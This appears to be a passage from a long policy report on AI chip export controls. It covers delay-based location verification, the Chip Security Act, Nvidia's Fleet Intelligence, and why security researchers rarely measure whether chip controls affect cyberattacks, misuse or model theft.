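Either limit is enough to show that a chip in Singapore is outside China, because the nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show the same, which leaves little time for network delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres.

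*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate a chip's position by combining its distances from several landmark servers. The chip's owner can distort this estimate by delaying some of the replies. An upper limit on the chip's distance from a server is less precise but harder to manipulate, since extra delay only makes the limit larger.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*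 (2025) estimates two to four years.

### What the check can't prove

A correct reply proves that a device holding the chip's key is within the calculated distance. That device must be the chip itself unless someone has copied the key. With a copy, an ordinary computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by differences in their hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the chips it had seen before, but only in small tests.

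The check also depends on the security of the firmware and the landmark servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough. If so, an owner might be able to remove the location feature by reinstalling an earlier version. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could report false times.

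A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply. If a chip stops replying, it may be broken, switched off or on its way to China, so BIS would have to investigate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends combining delay checks with physical inspections and having one organisation keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands. CSET thinks the system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

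Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Delay checks could therefore reduce smuggling without affecting rented compute, which, by ChinaTalk's estimates, gives Chinese companies more than twice as much computing power as smuggling does.

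### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, originally required exported AI chips to have mechanisms that "implement location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that includes "periodic on-site audits", so the department could apply the law without requiring any tracking feature inside chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text does not require surprise inspections. This worry is reasonable because a company that knows the inspection date could borrow chips or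 set up dummy servers.

The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

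The bill text quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a remote shut-off, or "kill switch", or a mechanism that disables chips in certain places. This would stop the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand one, but would not stop a manufacturer from building one voluntarily. Supporters' claim that the bill forbids kill switches therefore goes further than the quoted text.

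By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act, like the MATCH Act, was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland describes the act's requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final text probably still offers a choice between the two.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes a company official saying the software could locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

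*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or say what would happen to companies that refuse. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before a Senate committee three days later. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News says no outsider has checked that figure.

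The software runs on the data centre's servers and sends Nvidia information about each chip's use, power, temperature and errors. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the H100 or H200, it also checks every day that the firmware is genuine and unaltered, a process called attestation.

Attestation by itself identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia is working on a location check based on signal delay, but Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence doesn't describe one. If the software relies on internet addresses instead, an owner could disguise a chip's location by sending its traffic through another country.

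A smuggler also has no reason to install the software. Nvidia's new requirement may help with neoclouds that want to keep buying its chips, because Nvidia can refuse to supply them. It would do less about chips that pass through a chain of resellers.

### China's accusation about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" (hidden ways to access or control a system) in the H20. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence of a back door in the H20.

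Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a secret way into a chip would help hackers, no matter who it was meant for. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it.

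Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic ones. But the dispute shows that a tracking proposal can reduce trust in a chip before anyone has built the feature. Nvidia told CNBC "There is no kill switch" when it announced its monitoring software that December, Vietnam Star reports.

### Three features with different risks

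Critics of on-chip enforcement argue that any remote feature gives hackers another target in the machines that hold valuable model weights. The risk depends on what the feature can do.

| Feature | What passes between the chip and the outside | Main danger if someone abuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | a signed reply to a challenge | revealing where the chips are |
| Usage report | regular data on the chip's activity | revealing how a company trains and runs its models |
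| Remote shut-off | a command to stop, or permission to keep running | disabling many chips at once |

A location report can be very small. At one 200-byte reply an hour, a chip would take nearly 900,000 years to leak a model the size of Kimi K3. The greater danger is that a flaw in the software that reads the challenge might let a hacker run other commands. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the software short and letting outsiders test it.

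A central list of chip locations would also be useful to spies and saboteurs. CSET recommends that an independent organisation approved by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That organisation would have to protect the list as carefully as the servers.

Usage reports reveal more than location reports and need more software. By recording when thousands of chips work together, they could help BIS tell training from ordinary inference, which location reports can't do. The same records could show a rival when a developer is training a new model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists preventing unnecessarily broad surveillance as an unsolved problem for this kind of hardware.

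Nvidia says its monitoring program can only read data and can't change a server's settings. It has also published the program's source code, so customers can check what it collects. That makes deliberate spying easier to detect, but the program could still contain a flaw that hackers could exploit. Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, so customers can't inspect it in the same way.

Remote shut-off is the most dangerous of the three, because it lets someone outside the data centre disable the chip. A hacker who stole the right key could stop thousands of chips, including those in hospitals or banks. In another design, a chip works only while it keeps receiving permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this would discourage smuggling, because the authorities could withhold permission from stolen chips. But if the permission service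 failed, legally owned chips might stop too.

Foster plans to propose a version of this next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that each advanced chip would have to verify its licence to operate. The main risk of such a feature is that owners could lose the use of their chips. It does not by itself give anyone the model weights.

The critics' argument is therefore strong against remote shut-off and fairly strong against detailed monitoring. It is much weaker against a short signed reply, if the feature can send nothing else.

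### Could the same hardware protect weights?

Supporters say the hardware behind location checks could also make model theft harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends building chips with secure enclaves, protected areas that process data without exposing it to the rest of the computer. A developer could then encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to genuine chips with approved firmware. With a delay check, the developer could also require the chip to be near an approved data centre. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model.

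This is a good argument for attestation and encryption but a weaker one for making chips report to a government. Nvidia already sells chips with both protections, and a developer can use them without telling BIS where its chips are.

Both uses also depend on keeping the chip's secret key safe. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret signing keys from computers with recent Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needed physical access to the machine. This suggests that this kind of protection may work better against weight theft than against smuggling, because hackers rarely have physical access to the machine that a smuggler could take apart. The result doesn't show that anyone can copy the key in an Nvidia chip.

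## Why cybersecurity researchers rarely study these controls

Cybersecurity researchers routinely study hacking, fraud and the theft of AI models, but they have published little on whether chip controls affect these problems. Most work on the controls comes from lawyers, policy analysts and economists, or from engineers who design ways to track chips.

### A search for studies

A search on 4 December 2026 looked for papers that measure the effect of chip controls on attacks, misuse or model theft. It covered arXiv, a public archive where computer scientists post many of their papers, often before a conference or journal publishes them. It used twelve queries, four of them limited to papers from 2025 or later:

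- effect of semiconductor export controls on cyberattacks, AI misuse or model theft
- export controls AI chips empirical evaluation
- chip export controls and theft of AI model weights incentive
- compute scarcity threat actors cyber operations GPU access AI-enabled attacks
- semiconductor export controls China effect on innovation econometric difference-in-differences
- measuring effectiveness of AI chip export controls cybersecurity outcomes
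- distillation attacks by Chinese laboratories and chip export controls policy
- hardware-enabled mechanisms chip security location verification export control enforcement attack
- open-weight models misuse compute access policy chip controls inference
- chip smuggling GPU diversion detection export-controlled hardware
- economic sanctions or trade restrictions and cyberattacks, empirical study
- cyber espionage against semiconductor industry after export controls

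The first four to eight results for each query came to 45 different papers, of which 27 were about controlling or tracking AI hardware.

| Type of work | Papers |
|---|---|
| Law or policy | 12 |
| Hardware security or verification | 9 |
| Economic or technical studies | 4 |
| Machine-learning defences | 1 |
| Threat analysis (what attackers could do) | 1 |
| Threat intelligence (what known attackers have done) | 0 |

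None of the 27 papers appears to measure an effect on attacks, misuse or theft. The sorting relied mostly on titles and excerpts, so it could have missed a result reported only in a paper's full text.

A search this small can't prove that no such study exists. It did not cover the proceedings of the main security conferences, such as USENIX Security, except for papers also posted on arXiv. Finding no threat intelligence studies is especially weak evidence, because security companies usually publish that work on their own websites. One example is Proofpoint's 2025 study of attacks on Taiwan's chip industry, which linked the attacks to export controls.

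### The closest exceptions

The one threat analysis, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), comes closest to the question. Puri, who works at RAND, estimated how much compute an attacker needs for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took past campaigns from the literature and broke each into the texts, images and recordings it would require. He then measured how heavily each task used an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and simulated many combinations of model size and message length.

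A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip would have enough computing power for most of the campaigns, and ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Neither chip is under export control. A V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, so ten of them have only slightly more computing power than one H100, and 1/600 of the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Puri assumes that attackers would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and accepts that nobody has fully shown such models are good enough for all the campaigns. He also calculates what attackers would need rather than comparing what they did before and after the controls.

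Woodward and Rogoyski connect export controls with cyberattacks, but they examine what happens to allies' defences when Washington withholds a model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent got around the chip controls, partly by running its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie work at a security laboratory in Berkeley, but they studied whether Chinese companies could still build good models.

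### Trade and military advantage

Governments justify chip controls mainly by military and economic advantage, and researchers have largely judged them on the same terms. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in restricted and unrestricted technologies before and after the US restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted technologies relative to the unrestricted ones.

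*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, cites a study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, and historical research that found little sign that Cold War controls held back Soviet technology. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adjusted to the restrictions. These are reasonable things to study, but they provide no evidence about attacks.

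Some writers make claims about misuse without measuring it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says controls on compute "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". It supports this with a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation is good evidence that developers with more chips build better models, but not that the controls limit a criminal who downloads one of those models.

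The paper also compares AI chips to the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, whose export many countries control. The comparison is imperfect because a group can download a finished model, which it can't do with uranium.

The focus on trade and military power is well documented, but it can't fully explain why cybersecurity researchers rarely study these controls. BIS lists cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the dangers the November rule addresses, so researchers had an official claim to test.

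### Missing data

Licence records would show which companies lost access to which chips, but they are confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS must withhold licence applications, its decisions on them and evidence from its investigations, unless the commerce secretary decides that publication is in the national interest. Congressional committees can request the records, but university researchers generally can't get them.

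Court cases reveal some of the missing information, but late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes two American cases involving shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over alleged exports that began in October 2022. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million worth of servers. Investigators had to reconstruct both cases from shipping and payment records.

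Confidentiality makes it hard to study individual companies. Economists face the same restriction and have used patents instead, and researchers who estimate smuggling have used customs data and indictments. Security researchers could also work around confidentiality if they had good data on attacks.

Cybersecurity researchers rarely study these controls, partly because companies and governments hold much of the evidence. When an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer holds the logs, so only Anthropic could see how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude. Intelligence agencies hold much of the information about state hackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda, lists the likelihood of weight theft as an open question. It says people inside the US government or AI companies are best placed to work out how to protect model weights from the most capable states.

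An attacker who runs an open-weight model may leave no logs outside their own server. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the attacker can also switch off watermarks, hidden signs that a particular model produced an output. Puri notes that reports of attacks rarely disclose which model the attackers used.

The chips are even harder to identify. An investigator who has only a phishing email can't tell whether the model that wrote it ran on a smuggled H100 or a legally rented chip. There seems to be no systematic count of how many threat reports mention hardware, but investigators who can't identify the model are unlikely to identify the chip. The lack of attack data is the best-supported explanation for why cybersecurity researchers rarely study these controls.

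### The distance between a chip rule and an attack

An export control on chips can affect an attack only through several steps, and people respond at each step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that pressure on one part of the supply chain moves to other parts, but doesn't measure how much of it moves.

If a rule cuts a country's compute by 40%, and each later effect is half the size of the one before, then the quality of the country's models falls by 20%, attackers' capabilities by 10%, and the number of attacks by 5%.

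Even if attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, a researcher would need about 3,000 recorded attacks in each period for a 5% fall to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Attacks come in waves, so the number needed would be higher. By comparison, Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 covers about 30 targets.

This gives researchers a good reason to choose another subject. However, the evidence for all of these explanations comes from published research and existing data, not from asking researchers, so their actual reasons are unknown.

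### What security researchers like to publish

Security conferences may prefer new attacks and defences to evaluations of policy. The nine hardware papers in the search fit that idea. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, for example, Petrie (2024) designs a digital licence that a chip needs to keep working. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* includes the questions of how to verify a chip's location and how to stop its owner from faking satellite positioning signals. An engineer can answer these questions by building something and trying to break it.

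Conferences don't usually publish the papers they reject, so it is hard to know whether reviewers turn down policy studies or researchers don't write them. Technical researchers do sometimes evaluate government restrictions. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) measured how internet providers carried out the European Union's ban on Russian state media, and found that blocking varied widely between and within countries. Anyone with an internet connection in the right country can test whether a website is blocked. Missing data is therefore a more convincing explanation for the lack of research on chip controls than reviewers' preferences.

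### When export controls covered hacking tools

Security researchers reacted very differently to an earlier export control that affected their own work. About 40 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each country decides how to apply the shared list. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list, after human rights groups had drawn attention to governments that used commercial spyware against dissidents.

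The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also did one of two things:

- extract data, or change data on the system
- alter the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

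In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that these definitions would catch ordinary tools, since antivirus programs and operating systems also change how other programs run. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and repair software, which fitted the definitions of both intrusion software and the controlled products. They proposed controlling software that secretly sends people's data elsewhere, since surveillance depends on that step. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina had already made the case that August in the magazine of USENIX, the association that runs one of the main security conferences.

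The protest grew in May 2015, when BIS proposed its version of the rule. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) reports that BIS wanted to include tools for testing a network's security and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague. FireEye, Synack and other security companies formed a coalition against it, and Microsoft argued that licensing would slow the response to attacks.

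In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus said that researchers need an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove the flaw exists. An export lawyer told the Christian Science Monitor that export rules don't usually cause so much confusion. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* warned that controls on surveillance could restrict the wrong products, although other campaigners supported the new controls.

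BIS withdrew the proposal in July 2015. Ruohonen and Kimppa leave open whether the protest caused the withdrawal or BIS had only meant to invite comments, but they credit lobbying with changing the American position afterwards. The United States reopened the subject with the other Wassenaar members in December 2016, and the group's control list came to exempt the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyber incidents. BIS applied a version of the controls in March 2022, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports.

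The critics relied mainly on technical examples they already knew from their own work, and didn't need licence records or attack data. They also did not measure whether the controls protected any dissidents, so in this episode security researchers were defending their tools more than evaluating export policy.

Cybersecurity researchers have, however, measured the harm from the American encryption controls of the 1990s. To sell software abroad, companies had to include deliberately weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. The United States largely lifted these limits around 2000, but many servers kept accepting the weak "export" settings. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) scanned the internet and found that 15% to 30% of email servers still did. In 2016 researchers published DROWN, an attack that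 used an old protocol's 40-bit mode to decrypt traffic with much stronger protection. They found about a third of secure web servers vulnerable. Threatpost, a security news site, quotes them on the "continued harm" from rules that governments had lifted long before. *Mind the Gap* (2026) still checks websites for export encryption.

Researchers could measure this harm because they can scan any server to learn which kinds of encryption it accepts, but chip controls leave nothing comparable to scan.

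### Is the neglect reasonable?

Security researchers have limited time, and there is a good argument for spending it on something other than these controls. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), published the year the controls began, noted that the controls might not stop people from running or adapting models they could already obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company costs about £65. They also say that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A researcher who gets companies to install updates faster will therefore probably prevent more attacks than one who studies chip licences.

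BIS couldn't easily solve the problem by lowering its limits either. Puri found that common legitimate uses, such as predicting protein structures, need more compute than any of the campaigns he studied. Better enforcement would also help only partly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the people most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

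This argument is convincing for small attacks, where the controls have almost no direct effect. It is weaker for the delay in new open-weight models, which could affect thousands of attacks, and for weight theft, because one successful theft could matter a great deal. Governments already cite cyberattacks as a reason for the controls, so a careful study that found no effect would be useful to them.

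### Signs of change in 2026

Several of the most closely related works date from 2026, including those of Puri and of Woodward and Rogoyski. This doesn't prove a trend, because a third of the search queries excluded older papers. But American security agencies have also become involved. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory on distillation, which treats model copying as a problem for network defenders as well as trade officials.

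The security press has started to cover chip rules too. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the November rule on the day BIS announced it. Its article, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), connects the rule with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, but gives no evidence that the rule would reduce either. It otherwise discusses the rule mostly as part of the competition with China. It also describes the new restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries, when they mainly concern data centres elsewhere that serve companies from those countries.

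New ways of checking on exported chips could eventually provide some of the missing data. Avellar and Grunewald sort the methods that could be ready within about a year into those that verify a chip's location, those that verify its user and those that verify what the user does with it. Checks on use would help most in studying misuse. But if BIS collected the results under its export rules, the 2018 Act would probably keep them confidential too.

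## What researchers would have to measure

To tell whether chip controls raise or lower misuse and theft, researchers would have to follow the same actors through every step from an export rule to an attack. The table lists what they would need to know. An H100-hour is one H100, or its equivalent, running for an hour.

| Quantity | Unit | Possible source | Who holds the data | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
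| Compute available to each actor | H100-hours per month | sales records, rental contracts, licence applications | chip sellers, cloud companies, BIS | resellers and front companies hide the real user |
| Compute per harmful operation | H100-hours per operation | controlled tests, usage logs | AISI and other testers, AI developers | test networks have no active defenders |
| Location of that compute | share of H100-hours by country and provider | server logs, seized machines | cloud companies, AI developers, police | attackers route their traffic through other countries |
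| Misuse by route | share of incidents using a self-trained, downloaded or hosted model | incident investigations | AI developers, security companies, police | developers see misuse of hosted models and miss most of the rest |
| Thefts attempted and completed | number per half-year, by type | security logs, court cases | AI developers, chipmakers, intelligence agencies | victims miss some thefts and keep others quiet |
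| Delay in capability | months until an open-weight model matches a closed one | repeated tests of new models | AISI and other testers | the answer changes with the choice of test |

The best public figures are for delay and compute per operation, and both come from tests. Most estimates of available compute cover whole countries, so they are of little use for working out how much any one company or hacking group has.

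A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how researchers could estimate the compute used in real misuse. A Chinese app company used Claude to run thousands of fake profiles on dating apps, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If each message took 1,000 tokens of reading and writing, and the model had 50 billion active parameters, the operation would have taken one H100 chip about 220 hours, or just over nine days, at 30% of its top speed. This ignores the memory needed to hold the model. At 10,000 tokens per message, the figure would be ten times higher. Only Anthropic could replace these assumptions with data from its own records.

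The same case would be hard to classify by route and location. The company reached Claude through resellers, and it used a second model to suggest replies and a third to edit pictures. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's access key for about three weeks, so the billing records would have pointed to that victim.

### Why counts of attacks can mislead

Most public evidence on misuse and theft consists of attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report:

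reported attacks = true attacks × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a comparison of the half-years before and after a new rule.

| Half-year | True campaigns | Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | Reported campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20 | 50% | 60% | 6 |
| After, with better detection | 20 | 75% | 60% | 9 |
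| After, with fewer campaigns but more detection and disclosure | 15 | 75% | 80% | 9 |

Better detection alone could increase the number of published campaigns by half, and a researcher could easily blame the export rule. The number could rise just as much even if the rule stopped a quarter of all campaigns, provided developers found and published a large enough share of the rest.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show that the trend can depend on whether researchers count exchanges or accounts. Its June count works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000. Anthropic's September report implies 1.6 million exchanges a day, but describes one group of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size. So the daily count of exchanges rose by a factor of 2.5, while the number of accounts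 may have fallen. Alibaba may have used each account more heavily, or Anthropic may have found exchanges in September that it had missed in June.

If researchers count campaigns instead, they have to define what a campaign is. Alibaba's was about 1,500 times as large as the one Google reported, yet each counts as one. TuttoTech's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba, Moonshot AI e DeepSeek* (2026) explains that Anthropic treated Alibaba's accounts as a single effort because they all used the same fixed prompt. Someone copying a model with varied prompts might have appeared to be running several smaller campaigns.

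Disclosure is uneven too. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so a count of them partly reflects which cases its staff chose to include. Companies also tend to publish at the same time. Just Security notes that three American developers disclosed copying campaigns in February 2026, which would produce a peak that month even if the campaigns had started at different times. Researchers therefore need to know when each campaign began, when the developer noticed it and when the developer announced it.

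Developers could estimate their chance of detection in several ways, none of them perfect:

- They could run the same detection software over stored records from before and after the rule. This keeps the detector constant, but only works for records they have kept, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.
- They could have trusted testers run fake campaigns and see how many get caught. If a developer catches 20 of 40, its true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%, so 40 tests would reveal a large improvement but not a small one.
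- Two organisations could compare independent lists of the same kind of attack. If one finds 10 campaigns, the other finds 8 and 4 are on both lists, the total is about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. If they share tips and the overlap grows to 6, the formula gives only 13.

Anthropic came closer to a systematic count by searching 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Researchers would learn more from repeating such a search every month with the same method than from another set of striking cases.

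### What studies of sanctions and cyberattacks have found

*An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) uses public data to test whether countries under export sanctions spy more on the countries that impose them. It covers export sanctions in general, not chip controls. The study appeared in a Korean journal of international relations, and the arXiv search in the previous section did not find it.

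Each observation in the study is one country's behaviour towards another in one year, so Chinese spying on the United States in 2015 is a separate observation from American spying on China that year. The full data contain 747,716 observations from 2001 to 2020, and the main model uses 711,044 of them. Yoo and Lee took spying incidents from a database of state-sponsored cyber operations and sanctions from the Global Sanctions Database.

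Governments often impose sanctions on countries that already spy on them, so sanctions and spying could be linked even if sanctions had no effect on spying. To address this, Yoo and Lee first used past sanctions, voting in the United Nations and dependence on trade to predict which countries would face sanctions. They then estimated the effect of sanctions on spying, adjusting for the part of the sanctions that this prediction did not explain, which is meant to capture hidden causes of both. They also adjusted for rivalry, armed conflict, democracy, internet use and hacking ability.

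The coefficient for export sanctions was 0.927. Because the model uses logarithms, this means exp(0.927) = 2.53 times as many incidents, a rise of 153%. The published standard error of 0.383 gives a 95% confidence interval for the rise from 19% to 435%. In a second database that also includes hackers who don't work for a state, the rise was 96%.

This result supports the idea that restrictions encourage spying, but the method leaves room for other explanations. Yoo and Lee did not include a separate baseline for each pair of countries, on the grounds that such baselines can introduce bias when past events affect later ones. The estimate therefore comes partly from comparing hostile pairs, such as the United States and Iran, with friendly ones. They adjusted for rivalry with a yes-or-no measure, and in their model rivals have about 139 times as many incidents as other pairs. If the most hostile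 rivals are also the most likely to face sanctions, differences in hostility among rivals could account for much of the result.

The two-stage correction has a similar weakness. It works only if the variables that predict sanctions don't affect spying in any other way. But two countries that vote differently in the United Nations probably spy on each other more even without sanctions.

Yoo and Lee also warn that many incidents never become public. They adjust for changes that affect every country in a given year, such as a worldwide improvement in detection. That adjustment would not account for an improvement concentrated in the United States, which imposes many sanctions and has many of the companies that report on foreign hackers.

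Yoo and Lee's case study of China shows how hard it is to choose a starting date. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions from 2017, although the United States had tightened controls on China ten years earlier. Recorded Chinese spying on the United States fell in 2016, after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. The hackers may have stopped or become harder to detect. Yoo and Lee also say that the Chinese group APT41 attacked American chip companies more often after the October 2022 controls, but they cite only one trade magazine article for this, and their main data end two years before those controls.

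In *Iranian Cyberattacks*, Lutscher describes a study of denial-of-service attacks, a cruder kind of attack in which hackers send a website so much traffic that it stops working. He measured the attacks from internet traffic, so he could count failed and unreported ones, and compared their frequency before and after the United States and the European Union threatened or imposed sanctions. Attacks usually did not increase. They did rise sharply during the Crimean crisis of 2014, though patriotic volunteers were probably responsible rather than the Russian state. Attacks on the United States also rose after sanctions against technologically advanced countries.

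The two studies measure different behaviour, so they don't contradict each other. A government under export restrictions may want secrets but have little to gain from taking a bank's website offline. Lutscher's data avoid most of the reporting problem, but nobody can measure the theft of model weights the same way, because a careful thief tries to make the transfer look like ordinary traffic.

### Where each study design fails

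The simplest design compares attacks before and after a rule takes effect. It fails when something else changes at the same time, as usually happens in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so almost any measure of AI misuse would rise after that date. Companies that expect a rule also react before it takes effect, as Chinese chipmakers did when they stockpiled lithography machines.

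A better design adds a comparison group:

effect = change among exposed companies − change among comparison companies

Improvements in detection and new models should affect both groups, so the subtraction removes their effects. Researchers should first check that the two groups followed parallel trends before the rule. They also have to decide in advance whether to measure change in campaign counts or in percentages. If campaigns by exposed companies rise from 6 to 9 and campaigns by comparison companies rise from 4 to 6, subtracting the changes in counts gives an effect of one campaign. But both groups grew by 50%, so comparing percentages gives no effect.

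The comparison is also unreliable if the rule affects both groups. Chinese developers reach American models through shared resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a rule made one of these companies copy American models more, its resellers might open accounts that the others used too. A company that loses its rented chips may also buy computing time from one in the comparison group, which then has less compute for itself.

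Interviews and court records can reveal motives that a count of campaigns can't. An internal message in which managers order staff to copy a rival's model because they can't get chips would be stronger evidence than a hundred campaigns that happened to come after a new rule. However, court records cover only people who get caught, and defendants have reasons to lie about their motives. Officials can also misjudge their own policies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* describes a meeting at which RUSI asked current and former British, American and EU officials about sanctions on hackers. They thought that sanctions alone rarely stop attacks but can make others reluctant to work with the people named. Their testimony is useful, but it concerns a different kind of sanction from export controls, and most of them had helped to run such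 policies.

Experiments can separate the effect of compute from the effects of other events because researchers decide who gets how much. AISI's tests with 10 million and 100 million tokens are the nearest existing example, but a token limit is only a rough substitute for a chip limit, since an attacker with a tenth of the chips can often do the same work by taking ten times as long. To study chip controls, a tester could randomly give some human teams one server with an open-weight model, others ten servers, and others an account on a hosted model, then see how far each team gets against a defended network. This would measure how much compute helps an attacker, but not how many attackers a rule deprives of compute or whether a shortage would lead anyone to steal a model.

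### The November 2026 rule as a test

The rule on rented compute gives researchers a better opportunity to measure effects than earlier rules did, because its deadline affects some companies and not others. Data centres already above the rule's threshold need a licence by about 17 February 2027. The affected group would be the covered companies that rented from those data centres before 19 November 2026.

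There are three possible comparison groups:

- Chinese developers that rely on chips inside China. They face the same restrictions from American AI developers, but they tend to have less money or fewer foreign contacts.
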